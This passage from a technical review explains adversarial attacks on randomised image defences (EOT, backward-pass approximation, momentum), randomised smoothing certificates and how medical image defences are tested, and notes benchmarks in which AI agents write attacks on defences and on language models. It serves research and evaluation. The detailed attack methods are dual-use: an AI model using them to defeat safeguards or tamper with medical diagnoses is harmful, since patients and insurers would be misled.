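Data augmentation minimises the same kind of average over the model's weights, while the attacker maximises it over the pixels. The gradient of an average equals the average of the gradients, so the attacker can estimate it from m random draws:

∇E_t[L(f(t(x + δ)), y)] ≈ (1/m) · [∇L(f(t₁(x + δ)), y) + … + ∇L(f(t_m(x + δ)), y)].

At each PGD step, the attacker draws m new transformations, averages their gradients and moves every pixel according to the sign of the average. Suppose the gradient at one pixel averages 0.01 over all transformations but varies between draws with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the variation is normally distributed, a single draw gives the correct sign only 54% of the time. Averaging 10 draws raises this to 62%, and averaging 100 raises it to 84%.

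Xie and colleagues tested random resizing and padding against an attacker who prepared for 21 fixed combinations of size and position, and accuracy stayed at 32.8% or higher. They considered an attack on many more combinations computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues found that the perturbations had overfitted to the fixed combinations. When they drew new combinations at every step of the attack, accuracy fell to 0% with pixel changes limited to about eight grey levels. They counted an attack as successful only if the model gave the wrong answer all ten times it was tested.

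Attackers don't always need expectation over transformation (EOT). In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) repeated published attacks on random defences with one random draw of the transformation per step. In most cases they used smaller steps, more steps or both. Against random resizing and padding, 200 gradient computations per image were enough for a 100% success rate, compared with 30,000 in the original EOT attack. Against Guo and colleagues' transformations, 1,000 were enough for 99.0%.

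PGD can work without EOT because its steps add up. In the single-pixel example, ten steps with ten draws each take 100 gradient computations, as do 100 smaller steps with one draw each. If the average gradient stays the same throughout, the pixel ends up on the correct side of its starting value about 78% of the time in both cases. EOT becomes useful when the randomness is strong. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.5, a targeted attack by Gao and colleagues succeeded on 40.3% of photographs with 100 steps of ten draws each, and on 34.8% with 1,000 steps of one draw each.

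### Steps without a useful gradient

Averaging doesn't help when every draw has a gradient of zero. For shattered gradients, Athalye and colleagues introduced the backward-pass approximation (backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA). If g is the defence's alteration and f the classifier, the attack runs the image forward through the real g and f. When it works backwards to compute the gradient, it treats g as if it had changed nothing:

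∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, computed at the altered image g(x).

This is reasonable because a defence that preserves the diagnosis normally outputs an image close to the original. The gradient is slightly wrong at each step, so the attack usually needs more steps. If g changes the image too much for this shortcut, the attacker can replace g with a smooth approximation, again only on the backward pass. Using the approximation on the forward pass as well works much worse or not at all.

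Image quilting and total variance minimisation are both random and hard to differentiate, so Athalye and colleagues combined EOT with the backward-pass approximation. This attack reduced the accuracy of Guo and colleagues' strongest defence from over 60% to 0% at the smallest perturbation limit Guo and colleagues considered.

The same combination still works on newer systems. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (November 2026) tests AI agents that read web-shop pages as images. With JPEG compression as the defense, accuracy was 40.0% when the attacker did not know about it and 8.3% when the attacker did. With random noise, accuracy fell from 39.6% to 12.1%, even though the attack averaged just two draws per step. The test covered only 60 pages, but both drops are too large to be due to chance.

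### Exact gradients and the Barrage defence

The Barrage of Random Transforms was harder to attack because it chains many transformations, some without useful gradients. Raff and colleagues had tested it with a backward-pass approximation that used small neural networks to imitate the transformations. In *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022) checked whether those networks were good enough.

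They could not get the original code or weights, so they rebuilt the defence with 26 types of transformation and applied ten of them to each copy. They trained it on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and attacked it with 40 steps of PGD and EOT at ε = 16/255. The table also shows a version with only the 21 transformations that have exact gradients.

| Gradient used by the attacker | All 26 transformations (%) | 21 with exact gradients (%) |
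|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.1 | 87.4 |
| Imitation networks | 52.3 | 65.3 |
| Transformations treated as no change | 36.5 | 41.3 |
| Exact gradients where they exist | 25.2 | 26.1 |

The attack worked better when it ignored the transformations than when it used networks trained to imitate them. One reason is that each output pixel of an imitation network could depend only on input pixels up to 11 positions away, while cropping and enlarging a 224×224 photograph moves its contents much further. The networks were also trained on unaltered photographs, but during the attack they received images that earlier transformations had already changed. In a chain of ten transformations, one bad approximation can ruin the whole gradient.

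More than half of the accuracy the Barrage seemed to preserve therefore came from a badly approximated gradient. Sitawarin and colleagues recommend that random defences use only transformations with exact gradients, so that others can test them properly.

### An attack with less variance

The Barrage might have used poorly chosen transformations, so Sitawarin and colleagues tried to build the strongest random defence they could. They started with 33 types of transformation, all with usable gradients, and used an automated search to tune the strength or frequency of each for the highest accuracy under attack. The defence averages the predictions for 20 altered copies of each image. The table shows its accuracy at ε = 16/255 on Imagenette and 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

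| Attack | Imagenette (%) | CIFAR-10 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.0 | 81.1 |
| AutoAttack with EOT | 85.5 | 61.1 |
| Standard EOT | 70.8 | 33.8 |
| New attack | 6.3 | 29.9 |

AutoAttack did badly because its component attacks usually stop at the model's first wrong answer, which may have come from a lucky draw of the random transformation. Its special mode for random models did even worse, leaving accuracy on Imagenette at 88.6%, so a developer who relied on it would have thought the defence almost perfect.

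Standard EOT failed for a different reason. Its gradients varied so much between draws that the attack made little progress. In an idealised problem with a smooth, bowl-shaped loss, the attacker's remaining error after T steps is proportional to

1/T + σ/√T,

where σ measures how much the gradients vary. Once the second term dominates, halving the error takes four times as many steps, while halving σ has the same effect at no extra cost. The new attack reduces σ, or its effect, in three ways.

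It first changes the loss. Standard EOT computes the cross-entropy for each altered copy and averages the results. Cross-entropy has almost no gradient on copies that the model classifies correctly with high confidence, so the copies that already fool the model dominate the average, and the ones that the attacker still needs to change hardly count. The new attack averages the class scores over all the copies and maximises

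max over i≠y of z̄ᵢ − z̄_y,

where z̄ is an average score and y the correct class. Every copy now counts equally. In a test with 800 steps, this loss left accuracy at 58.3%, compared with 71.7% for standard EOT.

The attack also halves the part of the gradient that travels back through a ResNet's layers, but not the part that goes around them through the skip connections. Earlier work had found that perturbations computed this way transfer better between models, and a network with a new set of random transformations is in effect a slightly different model. This reduced accuracy to 51.7%.

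Finally, the attack uses momentum. It keeps a running total of past gradient signs,

v ← μv + sign(gradient),

and moves the image in the direction of v. A random error in one step then tends to cancel against errors in other steps. The best value of μ differs from one defence to another, so the attack keeps six totals with different values and averages them.

Momentum seems to have mattered most. The attack left accuracy at 51% without it, and at 23% with momentum but the old loss.

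However, part of the new attack's improvement comes from a simpler change. It uses the same types of transformation in the same order for all copies within a step, and varies only their strengths and whether each one is applied. Making this change to standard EOT reduced accuracy from 70.8% to 51.4%. The standard attack in the table did not include this change, so the comparison overstates the effect of the other changes.

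The high limit of 16 grey levels does not explain why the defence's accuracy fell to 6.3%, because an adversarially trained model without random transformations kept 37.1% accuracy at the same limit.

### Adversarial training on a random model

Sitawarin and colleagues then tried to fix the defence by training it on adversarial examples from their own attack. The table compares the result with models that have no random parts, under the study's strongest attacks.

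| Model | Imagenette, clean (%) | Imagenette, attacked (%) | CIFAR-10, clean (%) | CIFAR-10, attacked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.4 | 0.0 | 95.1 | 0.0 |
| Random transformations | 89.0 | 6.3 | 81.1 | 29.9 |
| Random transformations and adversarial training | 88.8 | 8.7 | 80.7 | 41.3 |
| Adversarial training | 78.3 | 37.1 | 81.9 | 45.3 |
| TRADES | 87.4 | 33.2 | 81.3 | 46.9 |

Adversarial training works only if the training attack finds perturbations that fool the model. The team could run only 50 steps per image, but on Imagenette their attack needed more than 1,000 before accuracy levelled off. Without momentum, the attack still left accuracy at 80% after 50 steps, so most of the training examples were probably too weak to make the model much more robust.

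On CIFAR-10, the standard expectation over transformation (EOT) attack came within four points of the new attack, which suggests that harmful perturbations were much easier to find there. Fifty attack steps could therefore produce useful training examples, and accuracy under attack rose from 29.9% to 41.3%.

Training against a 1,000-step attack might make the defence work on Imagenette, but with ten copies per step it would take 10,000 forward and backward passes for each image in each batch. The defence would also have to outperform adversarial training without random transformations, which was more robust on both datasets. On CIFAR-10 that method also had slightly better clean accuracy, so the random transformations added computation there without improving either measure.

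### Accuracy on transformed images

A model is invariant to a set of transformations if F(t(x)) = F(x) for every image x and every transformation t in the set. Developers train on transformed images to make the model invariant on clean images. Gao and colleagues argue that this training also tends to make the model invariant on attacked images, so the transformations no longer undo the attack.

They prove this for a very simple classifier. Suppose one measurement averages +1 in sick patients and −1 in healthy ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. The classifier answers "sick" if the measurement is above 0, and an attacker can shift it by up to 0.5. The defence adds a random number with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. Developers can then retrain the classifier, which moves its threshold from 0 to 1, and take a vote over many draws. With these values, the paper's formulas give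 these results:

| Stage | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) | Share of correct answers that survive the attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1 | 69.1 | 82.2 |
| Random number added | 71.1 | 60.9 | 85.7 |
| Classifier retrained | 76.0 | 63.8 | 83.9 |
| Vote over many draws | 84.1 | 69.1 | 82.2 |

Gao and colleagues measure robustness by the last column, the share of correct answers that survive the attack. This share rises when the defence is added, then returns to its starting value as retraining and voting restore clean accuracy. The random number lowers the classifier's accuracy both with and without an attack, and the surviving share rises only because there are fewer correct answers to lose. A paper that excludes images misclassified before the attack can therefore report an improvement when the defence has made the classifier worse.

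Real networks behaved similarly. Gao and colleagues applied up to six of the Barrage's transformations to Imagenette photographs, first with an ordinary network and then with one fine-tuned on transformed images. Fine-tuning raised clean accuracy above 90% but also raised the attack's success rate to nearly 100% at ε = 8/255. With strong Gaussian noise, a targeted attack almost never worked before fine-tuning but worked much more often afterwards.

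Despite this trade-off, a retrained defence can still hinder some attacks. The tuned defence on Imagenette had trained on its own transformations and still held standard EOT to 71%. Its clean accuracy was six points below an ordinary model's, so it was not fully invariant, and the remaining variation was enough to hinder a poorly designed attack.

To avoid the trade-off, Gao and colleagues suggest splitting a task into independent parts, each sufficient for a correct answer, for example by using different types of input. The attacker would then have to defeat every part with one limited perturbation.

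### Repeated attempts

Randomness also gives the attacker a new option, which is to submit the same image again. Lucas and colleagues call this the nag factor. If a random model classifies an image correctly with probability p on each attempt, it does so N times in a row with probability p^N. A perturbation with a 10% chance of success per attempt therefore works at least once in 20 attempts with probability

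1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88.

The attacker needs only the diagnosis from each attempt and computes nothing between attempts. A fixed model gives the same answer every time.

This calculation assumes that each attempt on that particular image has a 10% chance of success. An average success rate of 10% could also mean that one image in ten always fools the model and the other nine never do, in which case repeating the attempt doesn't help. Lucas and colleagues measured the effect of repetition by classifying 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test image. They compared a defence that draws new noise for every prediction with one that reuses the same noise. As the number of attempts grew, the random version became less accurate than the fixed one, whether each prediction used one noisy copy or 100. The images contained no computed perturbation, so an attacker would have benefited just from trying repeatedly.

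Voting over more copies makes repeated attempts less likely to succeed. If a perturbation fools the model on 30% of copies, at least one of 20 attempts against a five-copy vote still succeeds with probability 97%. With 101 copies, the vote is wrong about 0.001% of the time, and the probability that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds falls to about 0.03%. But voting over this many copies removes most of the randomness from the model's output.

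A defence that protects by averaging or filtering can keep that protection without the randomness. Lucas and colleagues used PGD to attack random and fixed versions of three defences. For majority voting over noisy copies, the two versions were equally robust once each prediction used about five copies. They were also almost equally robust for a defence that adds noise and then refines the image with an energy-based model, which scores how natural an image looks.

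The third defence adds noise and uses a diffusion model to remove it. It kept 88% accuracy with fresh noise, 67% with one fixed noise pattern, 83% with two patterns in rotation and 88% with three. Most of its robustness came from removing noise, but the 21-point gap between fresh noise and one fixed pattern shows that some variation also hindered this attack.

### Computing cost and limited queries

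Defenders reply that randomness still makes attacks harder. Sharad and colleagues defeated three random defences using EOT and the backward-pass approximation, but found that stronger randomness forced the attacks to use more steps or larger perturbations. They suggest that random classifiers may be safe where the attacker must work in real time or can make only very small changes.

Athalye and colleagues argue that a model is no more robust if an attack on it takes ten seconds instead of one. This seems right for most attacks on medical images, because a clinic that wants to alter a scan before submitting it to an insurer has hours to do so. Even 10,000 forward and backward passes take under two minutes if each lasts a hundredth of a second. The defender also has to do more computing, since the software classifies 20 copies of every patient's image while the attacker computes each perturbation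 once. Slowing the attacker would help more against an attack on a live camera feed.

Their reply is stronger when the attacker can only query the model. Suppose a small change to an X-ray lowers the probability of the correct diagnosis by 0.002, while the defence's randomness varies that probability with a standard deviation of 0.02. An attacker who queries each version of the image once will correctly judge whether the change lowered the probability only 53% of the time. To be right 84% of the time, the attacker must query each version 200 times. An attack that needs 1,000 comparisons would then take 400,000 queries instead of 2,000, which a service could easily notice or refuse.

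Gao and colleagues accept that random defences make attacks harder for attackers who can make only a few queries. In a 2022 blog post on the same research, *Can stochastic pre-processing defenses protect your models?*, they add that they found no evidence that such defences work against white-box attackers, except for randomised smoothing when it is used to certify answers.

The advantage shrinks when the defence averages its predictions. With 100 copies per prediction, the standard deviation in the X-ray example falls from 0.02 to 0.002, and the attacker needs only two queries of each version. A hospital that averages predictions to make diagnoses repeatable therefore also removes much of the noise that slowed the attacker. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, a paper from October 2026, similarly argues that random defences mainly add variance, which averaging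 is designed to reduce. It proposes instead a fixed distortion of the model's outputs that misleads the attacker in a consistent direction. This distortion did better than two older defences against EOT and another adaptive attack.

An attacker can also avoid queries by computing the perturbation on a substitute model, so limiting the number of queries does not stop this kind of attack. Lucas and colleagues note that later researchers overcame Xie and colleagues' defence by including its random transformations in their attack.

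### Attacks written by AI agents

Adaptive attacks used to require an expert who could study a defence, find its weak point and write new code. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI agents could do this work. They collected 51 implementations of published image defences and 24 simplified ones from a course. Each agent received a defence's code and 1,000 images, and succeeded if its attack cut accuracy to less than half the accuracy on unmodified images.

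The agents had to get the defended model running, make it differentiable, test the gradient with FGSM and then write a multi-step attack. In the first version of the study, from March 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best on the published defences. It got 31 of the 51 running, made 22 differentiable, produced a working FGSM attack on 13 and defeated 11. The attacks cost $0.51 to $3.74 per defence, depending on the model.

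Some agents reproduced a random defence correctly but did not realise it, because its outputs never matched exactly. When a defence had obfuscated gradients, the agents could follow the gradient but never worked out why this failed.

By July 2025, the published version of the study by Carlini and colleagues reported better results. A combination of agents defeated 37% of the published defences and 87% of the simplified ones, while Claude Opus 4 alone defeated 30% and 79%.

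No 2026 scores for this benchmark appear to be public, but agents have since succeeded at related tasks. In *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors*, Eniolade (2026) asked agents to test clinical models that use tables of patient data. The agents had to write four tests from pseudocode, including FGSM and an attack that uses only the model's answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 each completed all 18 runs, at total costs of $12 and $8 respectively. The task was much easier than attacking an unfamiliar defence because the instructions specified every method.

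*Claudini* (2026) is closer to original attack research, though its targets were language models. An AI agent repeatedly designed, tested and improved white-box attacks without human help, and its best attacks outperformed more than 30 existing methods. The 37% in the 2025 benchmark probably understates what current coding agents can do against image defences, because agents have improved considerably since then. A hospital should not assume that an attacker lacks the skill to adapt to a random defence. *Claudini* recommends this kind of automated attack research as the minimum test for any new defence.

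## Randomised smoothing and provable protection

A defence that withstands every known attack may still fail against a new one. Randomised smoothing avoids this problem for small perturbations, because it comes with a proof that no perturbation below a certain L2 length can change the model's prediction. The proof holds however the attacker searches, even if they know the weights and the noise level and average gradients over any number of draws. Most later work uses the version in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019).

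Developers first train an ordinary classifier f on images with added Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, keeping the original labels. When the model is in use, the software adds fresh noise of the same strength to many copies of an image, classifies each copy with f and outputs the most common answer. This vote defines a new, smoothed classifier:

g(x) = the class c that maximises P(f(x + η) = c), with η drawn from N(0, σ²I).

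The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier g. A single pass through the base classifier f can still fail under a tiny perturbation, as the noise-trained network did in the PRBench tests.

### Why a small perturbation cannot overturn the vote

The noisy copies of an X-ray form a cloud around it in the space of all possible images, and a perturbation δ moves the whole cloud by the length of δ. If that length is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap heavily. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) gives the same intuition that a small shift cannot change a distribution much, even when it completely changes f's answer on a single image.

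To turn this into a number, Cohen and colleagues look for the worst possible f. Suppose there are two diagnoses and f answers "pneumonia" on a share pA of the noisy copies. Of all classifiers with this share, the one that loses the most votes when the cloud moves has a flat boundary at right angles to δ. This follows from an argument like the Neyman-Pearson lemma in statistics. Only the distance along δ matters for such a classifier, so the problem reduces to a one-dimensional normal curve, and the share of "pneumonia" votes falls to

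Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ),

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal curve below z standard deviations. "Pneumonia" keeps its majority as long as ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(pA). No other classifier with the same pA can do worse, so the limit holds for a neural network too.

With σ = 0.25 and pA = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(pA) is 2.33 and the radius is 0.58. A perturbation of length 0.3 could at worst reduce the share of votes from 99% to 87%. When there are more than two diagnoses, the radius also depends on the runner-up's share, pB:

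R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

With two classes, pB is 0.01, which again gives an R of 0.58. If three diagnoses get 70%, 20% and 10% of the votes at the same σ, R is only 0.17.

Cohen and colleagues also proved that this radius is the largest that can be derived from the vote shares alone, because for any longer perturbation some classifier with the same shares would change its answer. A particular network may well be stable beyond this radius, but proving it would take more information than the shares.

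### Sampling and abstention

Nobody can compute pA exactly for a neural network, so the software estimates it:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies and take the most common answer as the candidate.
2. Classify 100,000 new noisy copies and count the votes for the candidate.
3. From this count, compute a lower bound on pA that holds with 99.9% confidence.
4. If the bound is above one half, return the candidate with the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain.

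The second step needs new copies because the votes that picked the candidate would tend to overstate its share. The last step assumes that all remaining votes go to a single rival, which keeps the guarantee valid but can make the radius smaller than necessary. In the example with three diagnoses, this assumption cuts the radius from 0.17 to 0.13, even before allowing for sampling error. It also means that a diagnosis that leads with 45% of the votes gets no certificate.

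Even a unanimous vote proves only a limited radius, because n identical answers show no more than pA ≥ 0.001^(1/n). At σ = 0.25 the limits are:

| Noisy copies, all in agreement | Lower bound on pA | Largest provable radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.38 |
| 10,000 | 0.9993 | 0.80 |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 0.95 |

A thousand times more computing therefore extends the radius only two and a half times.

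The software needs fewer copies to give a diagnosis without a radius. It only applies a binomial test like MedRDF's and abstains if the vote is too close. On ImageNet photographs at σ = 0.25, Cohen and colleagues found that it abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. They acknowledge that an attacker could exploit these abstentions. A perturbation slightly shorter than R can't change g's answer, but it may make the vote so close that the software abstains most of the time. In a clinic this would presumably send the scan to a radiologist, so the attacker could cause delay but not a wrong diagnosis.

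### One grey level on every pixel

A change of 1/255 to every pixel of a 224×224 greyscale X-ray has an L2 length of 224/255, or about 0.88, so the radius of 0.58 does not cover it. Spread evenly, 0.58 allows about two-thirds of a grey level per pixel, though the same certificate covers a change of 14 levels to any 100 pixels. Certifying a radius of 0.88 at σ = 0.25 would require a lower bound on pA of about 0.9998. A change of four levels to every pixel has a length of 3.5, well beyond the largest radius that can be certified with 100,000 copies at this noise level. Raising σ to 1 would make that radius possible to certify, but the noise would then have a standard deviation as large as the whole range from black to white.

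R doesn't depend on the number of pixels, so the same certificate does cover a four-level change on a 32×32 greyscale image, where the change has a length of only 0.50. Cohen and colleagues reply that larger images tolerate more noise. Averaging each 4×4 block of a 224×224 image gives a 56×56 image with a quarter of the noise, so developers can use four times the σ before large structures disappear, and the radius then grows as fast as the length of the attack.

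That works for an enlarged heart but not for a speck of calcium. At σ = 0.25 the noise has a standard deviation of about 64 grey levels. The 2×2 speck from the earlier blur example is 100 levels brighter than the tissue around it. If that tissue were uniform, about 11 other 2×2 blocks in a noisy copy of a 224×224 image would look at least that bright by chance, so the classifier could not reliably find the speck, however well it was trained.

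### Rotations, scaling and other transformations

The proof requires Gaussian noise, but the software can add it to quantities other than pixel values, such as a rotation angle. Suppose the software rotates each copy by a random angle with a standard deviation of 10°, and 99% of the copies get the same diagnosis. By the same formula, the vote is then stable under any further rotation of up to 23°. For scaling, the software adds the noise to the logarithm of the scale factor, because successive factors multiply and their logarithms add. A standard deviation of 0.1 and the same 99% agreement would certify sizes from 79% to 126% of the original.

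The argument requires two rotations in a row to equal one rotation by the sum of the angles. Digital images satisfy this only approximately because each rotation interpolates between pixels, so a valid certificate must allow for the error. In *RRISE*, Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) list Fischer and colleagues' 2020 work among the extensions of smoothing to new norms and transformations. *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* goes beyond geometry to changes in shape, size and style, which it represents with text prompts.

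A certificate for rotation does not cover pixel perturbations. The rotated copies of a clean X-ray and those of an attacked one are generally different images, and the two sets need not overlap. A classifier could therefore get every copy of the clean X-ray right and every copy of the attacked one wrong, so the votes over randomly resized or rotated copies described earlier give no guarantee against PGD. Gaussian noise varies every pixel independently, so the distributions of noisy copies overlap whichever direction the attacker chooses.

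### Denoising before the vote

Retraining the classifier on noisy images lowers its accuracy on clean ones. Developers can instead remove the noise from each copy before classifying it. The theorem still holds because a denoiser followed by a classifier is itself a classifier.

*Certification of Deep Learning Models for Medical Image Segmentation* (Laousy, Araujo and colleagues, 2023) used a diffusion model trained on ordinary photographs as the denoiser. The input to such a model is an image multiplied by √a, with added noise of variance 1 − a, where a depends on the diffusion step. The software therefore finds the step at which (1 − a)/a equals σ², the variance of the smoothing noise, multiplies the noisy image by √a and removes the noise in one pass. For σ = 0.5, a is 0.8. Denoising in many small steps gave worse results.

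The team certified outlines of organs on chest X-rays by taking a separate vote for each pixel across 100 noisy copies of the image. A pixel got a label only if the votes gave enough confidence that more than 75% of noisy copies would agree on it. This threshold fixes the certified radius at 0.67σ. The table gives Dice scores for their best network, and the first row is the score without noise or certification.

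| σ | Radius | Lungs | Heart | Clavicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.63 |
| 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.28 |

The method still segments the lungs under strong noise, but it loses almost all of the clavicles, the smallest structures. The certified scores somewhat overstate performance because they ignore pixels on which the method abstained, and the share of those pixels rose from 0.05 to 0.12 as the noise increased. On these 512×512 images, even the largest certified radius corresponds to an average change of only a third of a grey level per pixel.

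Denoised images still differ from clean ones. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) treats this as a distribution shift and trains the classifier to handle it.

### Certified accuracy on medical images

Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test images that the method classifies correctly, without abstaining, and with R of at least r. The most detailed results for medical classifiers come from *PromptSmooth* (Hussein, Shamshad and colleagues, 2024), which tested models that match an image to a written description of each diagnosis. PromptSmooth leaves the models' weights unchanged and replaces most of the words in the descriptions with vectors learned from noisy versions of 16 training images per class. Each certificate used 10,000 noisy copies of the image, and each test used 500 images. The table compares PromptSmooth with diffusion denoising.

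| Images | Method | r = 0.1 (%) | r = 0.25 (%) | r = 0.5 (%) | r = 0.75 (%) | r = 1.0 (%) | r = 1.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colon tissue, 9 classes | Denoising | 57.0 | 49.0 | 41.0 | 34.0 | 26.0 | 16.0 |
| | Learned vectors | 78.2 | 67.6 | 52.2 | 35.6 | 26.4 | 17.6 |
| COVID-19 X-rays, 2 classes | Denoising | 37.0 | 22.0 | 6.0 | 1.0 | – | – |
| | Learned vectors | 58.0 | 48.8 | 47.6 | 42.8 | – | – |
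| Pneumonia X-rays, 3 classes | Denoising | 40.0 | 28.0 | 12.0 | 1.0 | – | – |
| | Learned vectors | 34.4 | 31.2 | 27.0 | 23.6 | – | – |

These images have three colour channels, so a one-level change to every value has a length of 1.52. For at most 17.6% of the tissue images, the model's answer was both correct and provably safe from such a change. Radii of 1.0 and above also needed stronger noise, which reduced clean accuracy from 81.2% to 50.4%. The table shows the best of four noise levels at each radius, but a hospital would have to choose one.

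The X-ray results have almost no value as they stand. On balanced classes, a program that always gave the same answer would reach a certified accuracy of 50% with two diagnoses and 33% with three, at any radius. The learned vectors barely beat this baseline on pneumonia at r = 0.1 and fall below it on both datasets from r = 0.25. In the tissue tests, the model without any preparation for noise seems to have given a nearly constant answer at the three largest radii. Its clean and certified accuracy were both exactly 11.0%, about what always choosing the same one of nine classes would score.

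Hussein and colleagues report much higher figures for their full method, such as 45.6% on tissue at r = 1.5, but these are not guarantees. The full method also adjusts the vectors to each incoming image, so an attacked image would get different vectors from the original. The theorem applies only if f is the same for both images.

More recent medical work has not clearly improved on this. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (Dhar, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports up to about 7.3% higher certified accuracy on the NIH chest X-rays than earlier methods. Part of its theory requires that a network at most doubles the length of any change to the image because each of its blocks does. This is false in general, since two such blocks in a row can quadruple the length. The paper's baseline is also suspiciously weak. Plain smoothing at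 σ = 0.25 scores 0% on ImageNet at r = 0.5 in its tests, whereas Cohen and colleagues reported 49%.

*SafeMed-R1* is a system that answers questions about medical images. Pramana, Ray and colleagues (2025) describe how to certify it by randomised smoothing, but the 84.45% accuracy they report was measured under PGD attacks and has no certified radius. They call certification at the scale of real medical workloads an open problem.

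Smoothing also does not certify the model's stated confidence. In *CalCErt* (October 2026), Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues tried to bound the gap between confidence and accuracy on 11 MedMNIST tasks, under perturbations of L2 length up to 0.1. They sort predictions into bins by confidence. The bound for each bin is the sum of the gap on clean images, an allowance for sampling error, and the steepest confidence gradient in the bin multiplied by the perturbation radius. It held in 90% to 99% of bins for vision transformers on in-distribution data, but in only 23% for a ResNet-18 under PGD and distribution shift. The bound is a useful estimate but not yet a proof, because the gradients are computed on clean images and confidence may change faster a short distance away.

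### Computing time

Cohen and colleagues took 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet photograph. Park and colleagues calculate that 50,000 images would take more than 1,500 hours on one graphics processor at that speed. In Hussein and colleagues' tests, diffusion denoising took 4 minutes 40 seconds per image, even with only 10,000 noisy copies. A vote over 100 noisy copies, without certification, took only 0.15 seconds per ImageNet image, so a hospital could certify test images before deployment and use the faster vote on patients' images.

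Park and colleagues instead train a second network to predict the vote from the clean image in one pass. Its certified accuracy came within 0.84 percentage points of ordinary sampling, and the computation it saved made up for the training after about 100,000 images. However, the guarantee now holds with high probability only for images from the same distribution as those used to calibrate the network, which excludes attacked images and scans from a new machine. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, replace most of the sampling with a calculation on class probabilities. Their method cut computation nearly tenfold and ran up to 494 times faster on small devices.

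### Changes outside the radius

A hospital cannot know whether an incoming scan has been altered. It can only compute a radius around the image it received, within which the diagnosis provably stays the same. If that radius is 0.58 and an attacker's change was smaller, the original scan would have received the same diagnosis. If the change was larger, the software may report a wrong diagnosis with a large radius. It can also certify a wrong diagnosis of an unaltered scan, because the proof shows that the diagnosis is stable, not that it is correct.

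A certified model is not necessarily secure, as the 2025 position paper *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* argues. Changes that leave a scan medically unchanged can lie far outside the certified radius. If neighbouring pixels of a 224×224 X-ray typically differ by five grey levels, moving the image sideways by one pixel is a change of length 4.4. Camera stickers and generated X-rays can produce even larger changes. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes work on uneven noise, which certifies regions that extend further in some directions than in others, but the developer has to choose those directions in advance and an attacker can choose others.

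## How medical defences have been tested

Few medical defences come with a proof of robustness, so most are judged by how they performed against particular attacks, and almost any defence can look good against a weak attack.

### What a convincing test needs

The test has to assume that the attacker knows the defence. If the defence includes a filter, a vote or a detector, the attack has to differentiate through it. When that component is random, the attack should average gradients over many random draws, a method called expectation over transformation (EOT). The test should also include attacks that fail for different reasons, including one that uses class scores (logits) instead of probabilities and one that uses no gradients.

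Each attack has to run until more steps no longer lower the model's accuracy. A simple check is to double the number of steps. If accuracy then drops from 60% to 52%, the first attack stopped too early, and the second may have too.

The results mean little without the perturbation limit ε, its norm and the pixel scale. Readers also need the accuracy on unaltered images and the score of a program that always gives the most common diagnosis. All images from one patient should be in either the training data or the test data, not both.

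Small test sets limit how precisely defences can be compared. With 660 test images and an adversarial accuracy of 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 3.8 percentage points. That margin does not include variation between training runs, which can be measured only by repeating the training.

### Several diseases and disputed labels

Ghamizi and colleagues reviewed 16 peer-reviewed studies of attacks on chest X-ray classifiers, published from 2018 to 2021. All 16 drew their conclusions from a single dataset. Nine covered only two-way diagnoses, and nine tested only one network design. Fourteen used attacks that can be strong, such as PGD or Carlini-Wagner, but with very few steps and small limits on how much the image could change. Only two tried a defence that the reviewers considered strong, adversarial training in both cases. Five others used defences that were weak or that other researchers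 had already broken.

Chest X-rays also raise a problem that photograph benchmarks mostly avoid, because one image can show several diseases of equal importance. If a patient has three, an attack that only changes their order turns the top answer from one correct disease into another. Ghamizi and colleagues therefore propose k-robust accuracy:

|Tₖ ∩ Pₖ| / k,

where Tₖ is the set of the k top true labels and Pₖ is the set of the k diseases that the model ranks highest under attack. Suppose a patient has infiltration, atelectasis and effusion, and the attacked model ranks effusion, nodule and infiltration highest. Two of the three match, so the score for k = 3 is 0.67.

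An image with only one disease has one positive label, and the measure's definition doesn't specify which absent diseases should fill the other two places in T₃. Part of the score therefore depends on the order in which the software lists the absent diseases.

Attacks are harder to score when the correct label is disputed. Ghamizi and colleagues cite a 1959 paper that found a 32% error rate in readings of abnormal chest X-rays, and the CheXpert dataset has a separate label for uncertain findings. If two radiologists disagree about an image, an attack that moves the model from one reading to the other counts as a success or a failure depending on whose label the tester uses. Ghamizi and colleagues suggest comparing the model's top few answers with a consensus of clinicians. A simpler option would be to report separate results for images on which every reader agreed.

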